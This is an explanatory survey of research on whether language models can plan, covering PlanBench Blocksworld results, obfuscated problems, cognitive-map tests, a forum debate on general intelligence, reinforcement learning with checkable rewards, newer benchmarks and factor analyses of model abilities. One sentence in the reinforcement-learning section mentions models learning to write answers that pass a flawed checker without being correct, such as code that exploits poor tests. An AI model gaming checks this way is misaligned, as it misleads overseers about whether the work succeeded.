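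The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect and can get much better at prediction by learning what plans usually look like. Writers also tend to record the plan they settled on and leave out the dead ends. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, distinguish knowing which actions exist and what they do from choosing and ordering those actions so that none undoes what another needs. They expected models to have learned a lot about the first from the web and little about the second.

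In their view, people often credited models with planning because tasks like organizing a wedding barely test the ordering of steps. A list that mentions the venue, the caterer and the flowers looks like a plan, and a friendly reader will overlook an impossible step. A fair test needs a checker that ignores how sensible a plan sounds.

### PlanBench

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench in 2022 to test planning in language models. Its core is 600 Blocksworld problems. A program translates each one from the planning language PDDL into plain English, with all the rules spelled out. The model answers in English, the program translates the answer back, and another program, VAL, checks the plan move by move. A plan is marked wrong if any move is impossible or if it misses the goal.

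The 2023 study tested five OpenAI models, giving them a solved example before each problem. It also used two disguised versions of the same problems. One replaced the meaningful words with misleading ones, so that picking up a block became "attack" and an empty hand became "harmony". The other replaced them with random strings.

| Model | Plain words (of 600) | Misleading words (of 600) | Random strings (of 600) |
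|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |

GPT-3.5 planned no better than the older InstructGPT-3. GPT-4 did much better than the others but still failed about two-thirds of the problems. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one plain problem each, and 39 solved it, 35 of them with the shortest possible plan.

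GPT-4's answers to the problem with orange and red suggest that it sometimes followed the solved example in the prompt too closely. In English, it found a working plan with two wasted moves, because it also took red off blue. Given the same problem in PDDL, it lifted red, put it down and then tried to pick up orange, which still had yellow on top. In the solved example, blue sat on orange and the goal was orange on blue, so the right plan was to lift blue, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on blue. GPT-4 had followed the same outline with red in place of blue. When the problem used misleading words, it produced the same four moves under different names.

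*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), a later study by Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, describes a similar case in a plan written by a language model. The plan had the right form but named the wrong blocks. Its first move was impossible, yet swapping the names of two blocks throughout and deleting two needless moves turned it into the shortest solution. Across all the plans studied, an average of only 2.65 moves could be made before the first impossible one, whereas a classical planner's solutions averaged 8.4 moves.

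### What the collapse under obfuscation showed

A disguised problem has the same solution as the original, so a system that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both. Given a solved example, GPT-4 solved 206 of the original problems, 26 of those disguised with misleading words, and 12 of those disguised with random strings. Without the example, it solved 210, 1, and 0. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models' successes probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning.

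GPT-4's successes were also not concentrated among problems with short solutions, as they would be if it were searching for a plan. Even when the researchers marked its plans leniently, ignoring all preconditions and letting no fact become false, about 39% of its plain-word plans did not reach the goal.

Asking for written reasoning made the plans look more convincing but made few more of them correct. In one test, GPT-4 had to state the situation before each move and explain why the move was possible. It solved 214 plain problems, up from 206, and 54 problems with misleading words, up from 26. In one failure, it justified picking up a block from the table by listing the required conditions and declaring them all met, although the block was on top of another one. It continued in the same orderly way to the end and declared the plan valid.

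Despite the collapse, the models had learned something useful about planning. GPT-4's faulty plans made a good starting point for LPG, a classical planner that repairs a draft plan step by step. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 when it started from an empty plan and 20.1 when it started from random moves. When GPT-4 received VAL's report of the exact errors in a failed plan and tried again, it fixed 41 of 50 plans within 15 attempts. Both benefits largely vanished when the words were misleading, so the models' knowledge of blocks and hands was tied to the words used to describe them.

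Obfuscation also makes a problem harder in ways unrelated to planning. Nobody gave the disguised problems to the human volunteers, and people might well do worse if they had to "feast" one object from another while keeping track of which objects were "province". Random strings of 16 characters are long and hard to tell apart. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered this objection by giving GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised terms back into ordinary words. Its score rose only to 10%, although models translate well. This leaves open whether GPT-4 failed at planning or at applying a dictionary and planning at the same time.

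A weak score is also poor evidence of what more training could do. After Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved 122 of the 600, 20 times as many as before. They still took this as a sign that extra training has limited value. The gain was on only one kind of problem, though, and nobody reported how the trained model did on the disguised ones.

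By 2024, larger models had made progress only on the plain problems. Among the ten language models that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati compared, the best solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none solved even 5% of the problems with misleading words. Success on one version did not predict success on the other. Llama 3.1 405B solved the most plain problems, while the older GPT-4 solved about half as many but did best on the misleading-word problems. This pattern held for models that answered straight away, but in September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length first, solved 52.8% of the misleading-word problems.

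The scores of 2020 to 2024 are therefore a historical record, though they still count against the claim that any fluent system can plan.

A fluent but wrong plan can also mislead the people who rely on it. In a further experiment, 49 volunteers tried to solve a Blocksworld problem unaided, and another 48 saw GPT-4's suggestion first. The suggestions did not reliably improve accuracy or speed. Three people accepted a wrong plan as correct, and two of them submitted it.

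### Maps of rooms and friends

Blocksworld is an old puzzle whose solutions appear all over the web. Momennejad and colleagues therefore based their tests on experiments that had used pictures and videos and had never existed as text. They wanted to know whether models could build a cognitive map, a mental layout of how places or things connect. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the idea after rats wandered through a maze without any reward, then took the shortest route as soon as food appeared. Place cells in the hippocampus later gave the idea a physical basis.

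One prompt describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which has $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has $50. The model has to say which door to take. Then the layout changes, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The new text doesn't repeat that room 1 leads to room 3 and room 2 to room 4, so the model has to combine the old map with the change to conclude that it should now enter room 1.

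Momennejad and colleagues gave eight language models problems on six such maps, from simple lines and trees to networks with tightly connected clusters. Some problems described rooms, and others described friendships or objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 for two steps and 0.55 for three. It scored 0.21 when a change in the rewards required it to find a new policy.

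The clustered maps were the hardest. GPT-4 could correctly list which rooms were connected, but it failed in all 30 attempts to find the shortest route to a neighbouring cluster. When the researchers allowed more randomness in its answers, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. It invented connections that did not exist, took long detours or went in circles. Performance was worse on a tree of 7 rooms than on parallel lines of 12, so size alone did not explain the difficulty.

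Momennejad and colleagues think the models did well where the prompt already spelled out whole routes, because the models then only had to alter a step. On the clustered maps, the prompt gave individual connections, and the model had to assemble the route. This fits the Blocksworld results, where GPT-4 altered a solved example and went wrong when the new problem needed a different plan. But the CogEval researchers had no human scores for the written versions, and some people would struggle to find their way around 16 rooms from a paragraph of text.

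When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one shortcut problem rose from about 0.5 to a perfect 1, but GPT-4 did not improve on a similar problem with a teleporter.

### A universal planner, or language added to shared planning

These failures raised the question of what the models lacked. In 2023 people debated this on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the risks of AI, under Thane Ruthenis's post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ruthenis argued that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that humans have it while other animals don't.

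Ruthenis compared generality in a mind to a computer's ability to run any program. A machine with that ability is different in kind from one that falls just short, even if both are slow. To be general in this way, a mind must be able to form concepts of any sort, including ones nobody has needed before, and must have a planning procedure that can use any concept it forms. An animal that tries a new fruit learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it in the same act, but a person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out a strategy before playing it.

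The commenter cfoster0 disagreed, arguing that other animals also have working memory, pursue goals and experiment with different approaches, and seem to plan in much the same way as people. On this view, humans pulled ahead because language and culture let each generation add to what the last one knew. Our ancestors once found the world as baffling as any other species did, and they came to understand it through centuries of work, without a new planning procedure. An explanation based on language and culture alone is simpler than one that also requires a special property.

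Ruthenis replied that if language needed no special procedure, many more species should have developed something like the culture of early humans. cfoster0 had no detailed answer, though other explanations are available. Another reader suggested that our hands' unusual skill with tools made intelligence and cultural learning more useful to us than to other animals.

Animal experiments give cfoster0 some support. New Caledonian crows can match a tool to a problem they can no longer see, which does not fit well with the idea that animals learn only by tasting and trying. But the crows' plans were short and aimed at food, and Ruthenis could accept these results and still say that no crow can plan with a concept it has just been told about.

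The two sides also read language models differently. Ruthenis held that they had a huge stock of ready-made problem-solving routines with blanks to fill in. A model that has never seen the word "vulpnftj" can still handle a prompt that sets it equal to −1, because it has a routine for variables and puts the new name in the blank. The post described such a model as having plenty of "crystallized" intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, but "zero fluid intelligence", the ability to work out new methods. Ruthenis held that making models larger would not change this, but that the abilities of a system with the missing procedure would leap.

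cfoster0 pointed to a long history of abilities that people had thought would require general intelligence, such as logic, strategy games and the use of language. Engineers had reproduced them one at a time without it. There was no reason to expect a great threshold ahead, and planning would probably improve bit by bit too. Another commenter made this into a prediction, that a good test would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in the models of 2023 and steady growth after that.

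Ruthenis and cfoster0 also disagreed about whether language brings planning with it. Ruthenis thought that nobody can have language and culture without the universal planner. Fluent models that plan badly seem to contradict this, but Ruthenis answered that they don't have language in the relevant sense, since their replies are reflexes. cfoster0 took the same models as proof that language can exist without a universal planner. The two were partly using different meanings of "language", with Ruthenis's closer to functional competence and cfoster0's closer to formal competence. Ruthenis's meaning preserves the link between language and planning, but an evaluator would have to establish that a model can plan before saying that it has language, so language could no longer be used to predict planning.

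PlanBench fits fairly well with the idea that models fill in blanks in a stock of routines, because GPT-4 did best when it could put new names into a familiar plan. It also fits cfoster0's view, since a model that has read many finished plans but had little practice making them might fail in the same way. Ruthenis conceded that testing a model on a newly invented game would prove little, because the game might resemble ones in its training data. That makes the claim about fluid intelligence very hard to refute with any single test.

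A year later, o1-preview's scores on disguised problems rose suddenly, which resembles the leap that Ruthenis expected. But the model still failed almost half of those problems, and a planner that can use any concept should not find them so difficult, since none had more than five blocks. Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that a newly formed general intelligence might at first be weak and have little influence on what the system does.

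## How language models came to plan, late 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, solved about half of the Blocksworld problems with misleading words. Developers make a reasoning model by taking a language model that already writes well and training it further, by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Within two years, such models rivalled the best classical planners on some problems.

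### Training on answers that a program can check

Text prediction rewards a model for each word that matches what a person wrote. If the text is "load the package in Paris, drive to London, unload it" and the model writes "London" instead of "Paris", it gets most of the credit because every other word matches, but its plan fails at the first step.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards the result instead. Developers need a supply of problems and a program to check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable fields, including mathematics, where software can check a formula or a proof, and programming, where tests can check the code. *RLVE* (2025) gives sorting as a simple example. One program generates lists of numbers, another checks whether the model has sorted them correctly, and a difficulty setting makes the lists longer.

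*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) states the goal as making the average reward as high as possible, where the reward for an answer y to a problem with the correct answer y* is

R(y, y*) = 1 if y matches y*, and 0 otherwise.

The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Nobody specifies which intermediate steps the model should write. If it succeeds more often when it writes down where every block is, or when it goes back to correct a mistake, training will make those steps more common, even though they seldom appear in text written by people.

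The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, which helps the model keep its original fluency. But if the checker has gaps, the model can learn to write answers that pass without being correct, such as code that exploits poor tests.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, applied this training directly to planning. They first trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to imitate a classical planner's solutions in ten domains, which are kinds of problem with their own rules. They then had the model generate three plans for each problem and evaluated them with VAL, the program that checks plans in PlanBench. The reward was 1 for a plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for a legal plan that fell short, and −0.1 for a plan with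 an impossible move.

If the three plans earn 1, 0.1 and −0.1, their average is 0.33. The first plan is 0.67 above average, and the others are 0.23 and 0.43 below. Training therefore pushes the model towards the first plan and away from the others, even if the first looks nothing like the classical planner's solution.

On new problems from the ten domains, 78.1% of the plans were valid after one round of imitation and one of reinforcement learning, compared with 75.2% after two rounds of imitation and 82.9% after three. The clearest difference appeared when the researchers shortened the notation for plans. The model then solved 4% of Blocksworld problems with imitation alone and 92% with reinforcement learning.

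Neither method produced a general planner. On 500 problems from two domains not in the training data, every version of the model scored zero. Its plans used the right notation and seldom broke a rule, but they went in loops or wandered without reaching the goal. Belcamino and colleagues think a larger model or more varied problems might have improved the results.

### Reasoning models in early 2025

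Some companies offered nearly the same model with and without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison than unrelated models do. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested two such pairs on 93 problems from five domains. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 54 problems without its extended thinking mode and 59 with it. Gemini 2 Flash solved 22, and its reasoning variant solved 33. The classical planner Fast Downward solved 91.

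Reasoning helped most with stacking blocks, where Claude went from solving 16 of 20 problems to solving all 20, and Gemini went from 2 to 8. It hardly helped with problems in which a robot bartender has to keep its glasses and shakers clean. Claude solved none of those 14 without extended thinking and one with it. A gain of five problems out of 93 could be partly luck.

In March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp still wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models "fail to plan reliably" and that explicit reasoning usually did not carry over to larger tasks. They reached a different conclusion in their next study.

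### 360 new problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the answers. The new problems were much larger than PlanBench's, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 moves.

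Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. Three leading classical planners had 30 minutes for each problem. The models also attempted an obfuscated version of every problem. Obfuscation does not make a problem harder for a classical planner.

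| System | Solved with meaningful names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

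Fluency revealed little about planning in the three OpenAI models. All three wrote fluent English, but GPT-5 solved ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, whose few successes all disappeared when the names were removed. The versions that Corrêa and colleagues tested were dated April and August 2025, only four months apart.

OpenAI changed more than one thing between models, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it fits the result for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which solved nearly eight times as many problems as GPT-4.1.

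Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, solved 234. Gemini's lead came from two domains. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23. In Spanner, it solved all 45 to Scorpion Maidu's 30. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156.

In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate where he has to tighten some nuts, and each spanner works only once. He can't fail if he picks up every spanner on the way, however long the path is. Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, has no strategy this simple, and one push into a corner can make the problem impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well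 where the same pattern of actions repeats.

### Planning without meaningful names

Every model that had solved any problems solved fewer when the names were random strings, but the drop was smallest for the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Models before o1-preview had failed nearly all the problems they could otherwise solve when the names were disguised.

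A model might still recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought, which Google makes visible to users, and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport but never the other four domains. If its success with random strings depended on this recognition, it should have done much worse in those four.

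The model's total fell by seven problems in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. A model can use a familiar pattern without naming it, so training data may still have helped, but remembering well-known puzzles can't be the main explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still benefited from the meaning of the words. It wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, which is safe but wastes moves.

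The classical planners also used far fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

Comparisons between language models and classical planners depend on the choice of problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) deliberately used problems that would strain classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 in Blocksworld and all 48 in another domain, while Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 within five minutes each.

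### Checking a step and judging what is reachable

Planning involves several skills, which a total score can hide. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the *Idea2Plan* team) looked for these skills in eleven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight types. They answered directly, after written reasoning and, in most cases, with an agent program that let them keep notes in files.

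Some questions concern single steps, such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, or which move in a plan is the first impossible one. An example from the Paris delivery is whether the truck can load the package now. Other questions, such as whether the package could ever reach Rome, require considering every possible sequence of moves. These include which facts could ever become true, which action can never become possible, and what every successful plan must bring about along the way.

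Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, each test-taker has one ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is two points higher, it is 88%.

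With two abilities, each question has two difficulties, and the researchers compared two ways of combining them. In one, the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. In the other, the test-taker needs both:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a question tests two abilities, and a model is three points above the difficulty for the first and two points below the difficulty for the second. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first ability by two points increases this only to about 12%. If a surplus in one ability could fully offset a shortfall in the other, the same improvement would raise the chance from 73% to 95%.

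The version that requires both abilities fitted the answers best on two standard measures that penalise complexity, while the additive version did worse than the one-ability model on both. But the best two-ability model predicted answers held back from the analysis only slightly better than the one-ability model, getting 86.1% right compared with 84.7%. Models with three or four abilities predicted slightly better still, so two is more a convenient summary than an exact count.

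The first ability mostly concerned single steps, and the second mostly concerned what is reachable. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first but hardly affected the second. Keeping notes in files improved the first and reduced the second. In a regression, model size had a coefficient of 4.34 for the first ability and 0.07 for the second. The corresponding coefficients were 1.81 and −0.39 for written reasoning, and 1.97 and −1.19 for keeping notes in files.

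The division is less clean than it appears from these figures. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 57% of the questions about which facts could become true, but only 39% of those that asked for every action possible now, which is a single-step task. It did worst at naming an action that can never become possible, scoring 7%. Nearly every model failed at this task, so it is of little use for comparing them.

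### What the models' internal activity contained

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the information or because it fails to use it. To find out which, Huang and colleagues gave models candidate answers to judge and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether each candidate was valid.

The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, which suggests that the model contained useful information that its answers did not reflect. In 18% both were wrong. The gap was widest on the question of what an action changes, where the probe was right 88% of the time. On two of the three reachability tasks, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, so the activity contained much less that a simple classifier could use.

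Another experiment gave Qwen3.5-27B the missing information, a complete list of what was reachable, produced by a program. The model's score on one of these tasks rose from 57% to 70%. A list altered to support the wrong answer pushed the score well below the model's score without a list, so the model was clearly using it. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or searched it wrongly. Whenever the program's list was right, the model answered correctly, across all eight kinds of question.

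Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can make a model much better at checking steps without making it better at working out where those steps can lead. They did not test the leading commercial models, and they accept that larger models or different training might improve the second ability.

### Sliding tiles, 2025 and 2026

The 8-puzzle tests both skills with simple rules. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3-by-3 grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. No solvable arrangement needs more than 31 moves.

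*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on 50 of these puzzles, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% when given only the rules and 30% when the prompt also demonstrated a search method. Gemini solved one puzzle under one type of prompt and none under the others. Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making impossible moves.

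Allowing up to three more attempts raised GPT-5-Thinking's best score to 68%. Each new attempt continued from the last legal position, and the model was told what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, though the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

Schepanowski and Ling then removed the need to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, the model was given the board and a list of legal moves to choose from. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. But each turn was a new request with no history beyond the previous move, so the model had no record of earlier positions and had to plan again. The test therefore measured the ability to replan at every turn as much as the ability to make one plan and follow it.

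In October 2026, Cheng and Ling's *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* tested newer models on 4-by-4 sliding puzzles, some with up to three blocked squares. Each model had to write its whole solution in one response without tools. The 320 boards had shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried each board three times.

| Model | Solved | Legal moves but goal not reached | Illegal move | Solved in the fewest possible moves |
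|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 960 | 0 | 0 | 26.7% |
| Fable 5 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 24.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 10.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 135 | 17 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 142 | 16 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 338 | 46 | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 389 | 33 | 0.8% |

The top three models also solved all 80 harder boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, but they wasted many moves. Even Astra took about 71 more than necessary on average. The weaker models rarely made illegal moves, but mostly made a long series of legal ones and stopped without reaching the goal, as Belcamino's small model did in unfamiliar domains.

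The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different kinds of boards. The 2025 puzzles were random, whereas Cheng and Ling used only boards that a player can solve by moving some tile closer to its place at every step. Random boards can be harder to plan because they may require moving a tile away from its place first. Still, GPT-5-Thinking often failed on a smaller grid with solutions of at most 31 moves, while the best models a year later made no errors on solutions of up to 60 moves. The easier boards probably explain only part of that difference.

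### Why studies of the same period disagree

In the same month that Cheng and Ling reported perfect scores, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* reported that four other models failed most problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The models ignored preconditions, and agents that could have checked the state of the world often acted without doing so. The most expensive prompting methods cost up to 20 or 30 times more without improving the average result. The researchers concluded that success depended mainly on the underlying model.

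In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with a very large set of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% accuracy, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reached 19%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion got nothing right. Researchers can therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether language models can plan, depending on whether they test the leading models or small or older ones.

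Models also differ in how much they depend on meaningful names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems a few at a time. One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all renamed. That is a relative drop of 41%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's and far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6%. The model attempted a plan every time, but more of its moves were malformed or impossible as more terms changed.

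The form of the question can matter even more. Huang and colleagues' models were right about 3% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible. When given a candidate action and asked for a yes or no, they were right 63% of the time with written reasoning. Guessing would account for much of that 63%, but a yes-or-no test would still make the models look far better at the task than they are.

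Solution length also matters, though the length at which models start to fail has changed. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested long plans with simplified Sokoban puzzles and found that reasoning models got steadily worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving the models software to state, check and solve the problems improved their results only modestly. The decline on longer solutions is consistent with the weaker models' errors on sliding-tile puzzles, but not with the best models' perfect scores.

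### Solving every problem of a kind

Stronger models make better use of tools. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 domains. For each domain, they asked it to write a program that solves every problem in the domain, however large, and then prove that the program always works. For Spanner, such a program would tell the man to collect every spanner on the path and use a different one for each nut.

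GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the programs and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof. It succeeded in 12 of the 13 domains. Earlier automatic methods had produced such proofs only for very simple domains or restricted versions of them. The same model had failed to solve one in six sliding puzzles when it had to write out every move without tools.

The researchers had to supply each domain's rules, a definition of which problems belong to it, and its invariants. An invariant is a statement that stays true whatever actions anyone takes, such as that the man is never in two places at once. Invariants help determine which states a problem can reach, so GPT-5.6 Sol was given some of the information that the smaller models in Huang and colleagues' study had the most trouble inferring.

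## Whether language and planning scores rise together across models, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both wrote fluent English, but GPT-5 was by far the better planner, so planning can improve with no visible gain in fluency. Comparing two models doesn't show whether better writers also tend to be better planners across hundreds of models. Since 2023, researchers have used methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests to study how models' abilities vary together.

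### How factor analysis works

Researchers take a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation is close to 1 if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if the models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

Factor analysis then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. Its formula is

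x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, rescaled so that the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The vector f is the model's level on each factor, and L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The term e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, which may come from luck or from a skill that only one test needs.

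Suppose there is one factor, with a loading of 0.9 for a mathematics test, 0.8 for a coding test and 0.3 for a grammar test. A model whose level on the factor is 1.5 should score 1.35 in mathematics, 1.2 in coding and 0.45 in grammar. If it scores 1.2 in mathematics, e is −0.15 for that test. The loadings also imply that mathematics and coding should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and mathematics and grammar at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

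The software works in the opposite direction, from the correlations to the loadings that come closest to reproducing them. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which here is 81%, 64% and 9%. When researchers report that one factor explains 51% of the variance, they mean the average of these shares. If some tests correlate more strongly than one factor can account for, the analysis needs another factor.

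The method has two limitations that matter for fluency. The factors depend on which tests are included, so ten mathematics tests and one grammar test will produce a large mathematics factor. Factors also describe only differences between test-takers, so fluency can drop out of the analysis once every model is fluent, just as a study of professional cyclists would find no factor for balance because they all balance well.

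### A separate factor for predicting text

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tests. The models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters and included GPT-3 and several versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores. The researchers named them comprehension (tasks such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (which includes school mathematics) and language modelling.

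The language-modelling factor is the closest of the three to formal linguistic competence. Three of its four main tests measure how well a model predicts the next piece of real text, including tweets and samples of English from around the world. The fourth is BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one.

The language-modelling and reasoning factors correlated at 0.22, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.14 and 0.53. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored highest on reasoning, at 3.58, and scored 0.47 on language modelling. GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modelling, at 1.22, and slightly below average on reasoning.

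Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, helps explain the split. It correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues find this logical, because such training moves a model away from predicting text and towards giving useful answers. The language-modelling factor is therefore an imperfect measure of fluency, since a chatbot can write excellent prose and still be worse than an untuned model at guessing the next word of an arbitrary web page.

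Twenty-nine models is a small sample for an analysis of 27 tests, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it grouped the tests in nearly the same way.

### One factor across 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning with new problems, knowledge of particular subjects, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

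All 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. A smaller factor captured what the knowledge and reading tests shared beyond that. The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96.

The result seems to contradict Burnell and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies counted different abilities as language. Ilić and Gignac didn't test grammar or text prediction. Their reading and writing tests were school exams in European and American history, and Winogrande, a test of ambiguous sentences. In one Winogrande question, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model has to say which place is small. Both answers make grammatical sentences, so the model can't choose by grammar alone and has to work out why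 someone would move a couch.

Scores on Winogrande correlated at 0.95 with a test that Ilić and Gignac classed as reasoning, and the history exams correlated at 0.94 or more with the subject-knowledge tests. "Language" tests like these measure functional competence, so their scores will rise with planning scores partly because both need the same reasoning.

### Epoch AI's index and its second dimension

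Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compares models on a wider range of tests. Across 17 tests, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73, based on how the tests rank the models and not on the size of the gaps between them. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI therefore takes the view that a single dimension captures most of what the tests measure, and it combines dozens of tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

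The figure of 0.68 measures roughly how well a model's rank in one category, such as coding, predicts its rank in another, such as mathematics. Epoch AI's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figure is not a correlation between language and planning.

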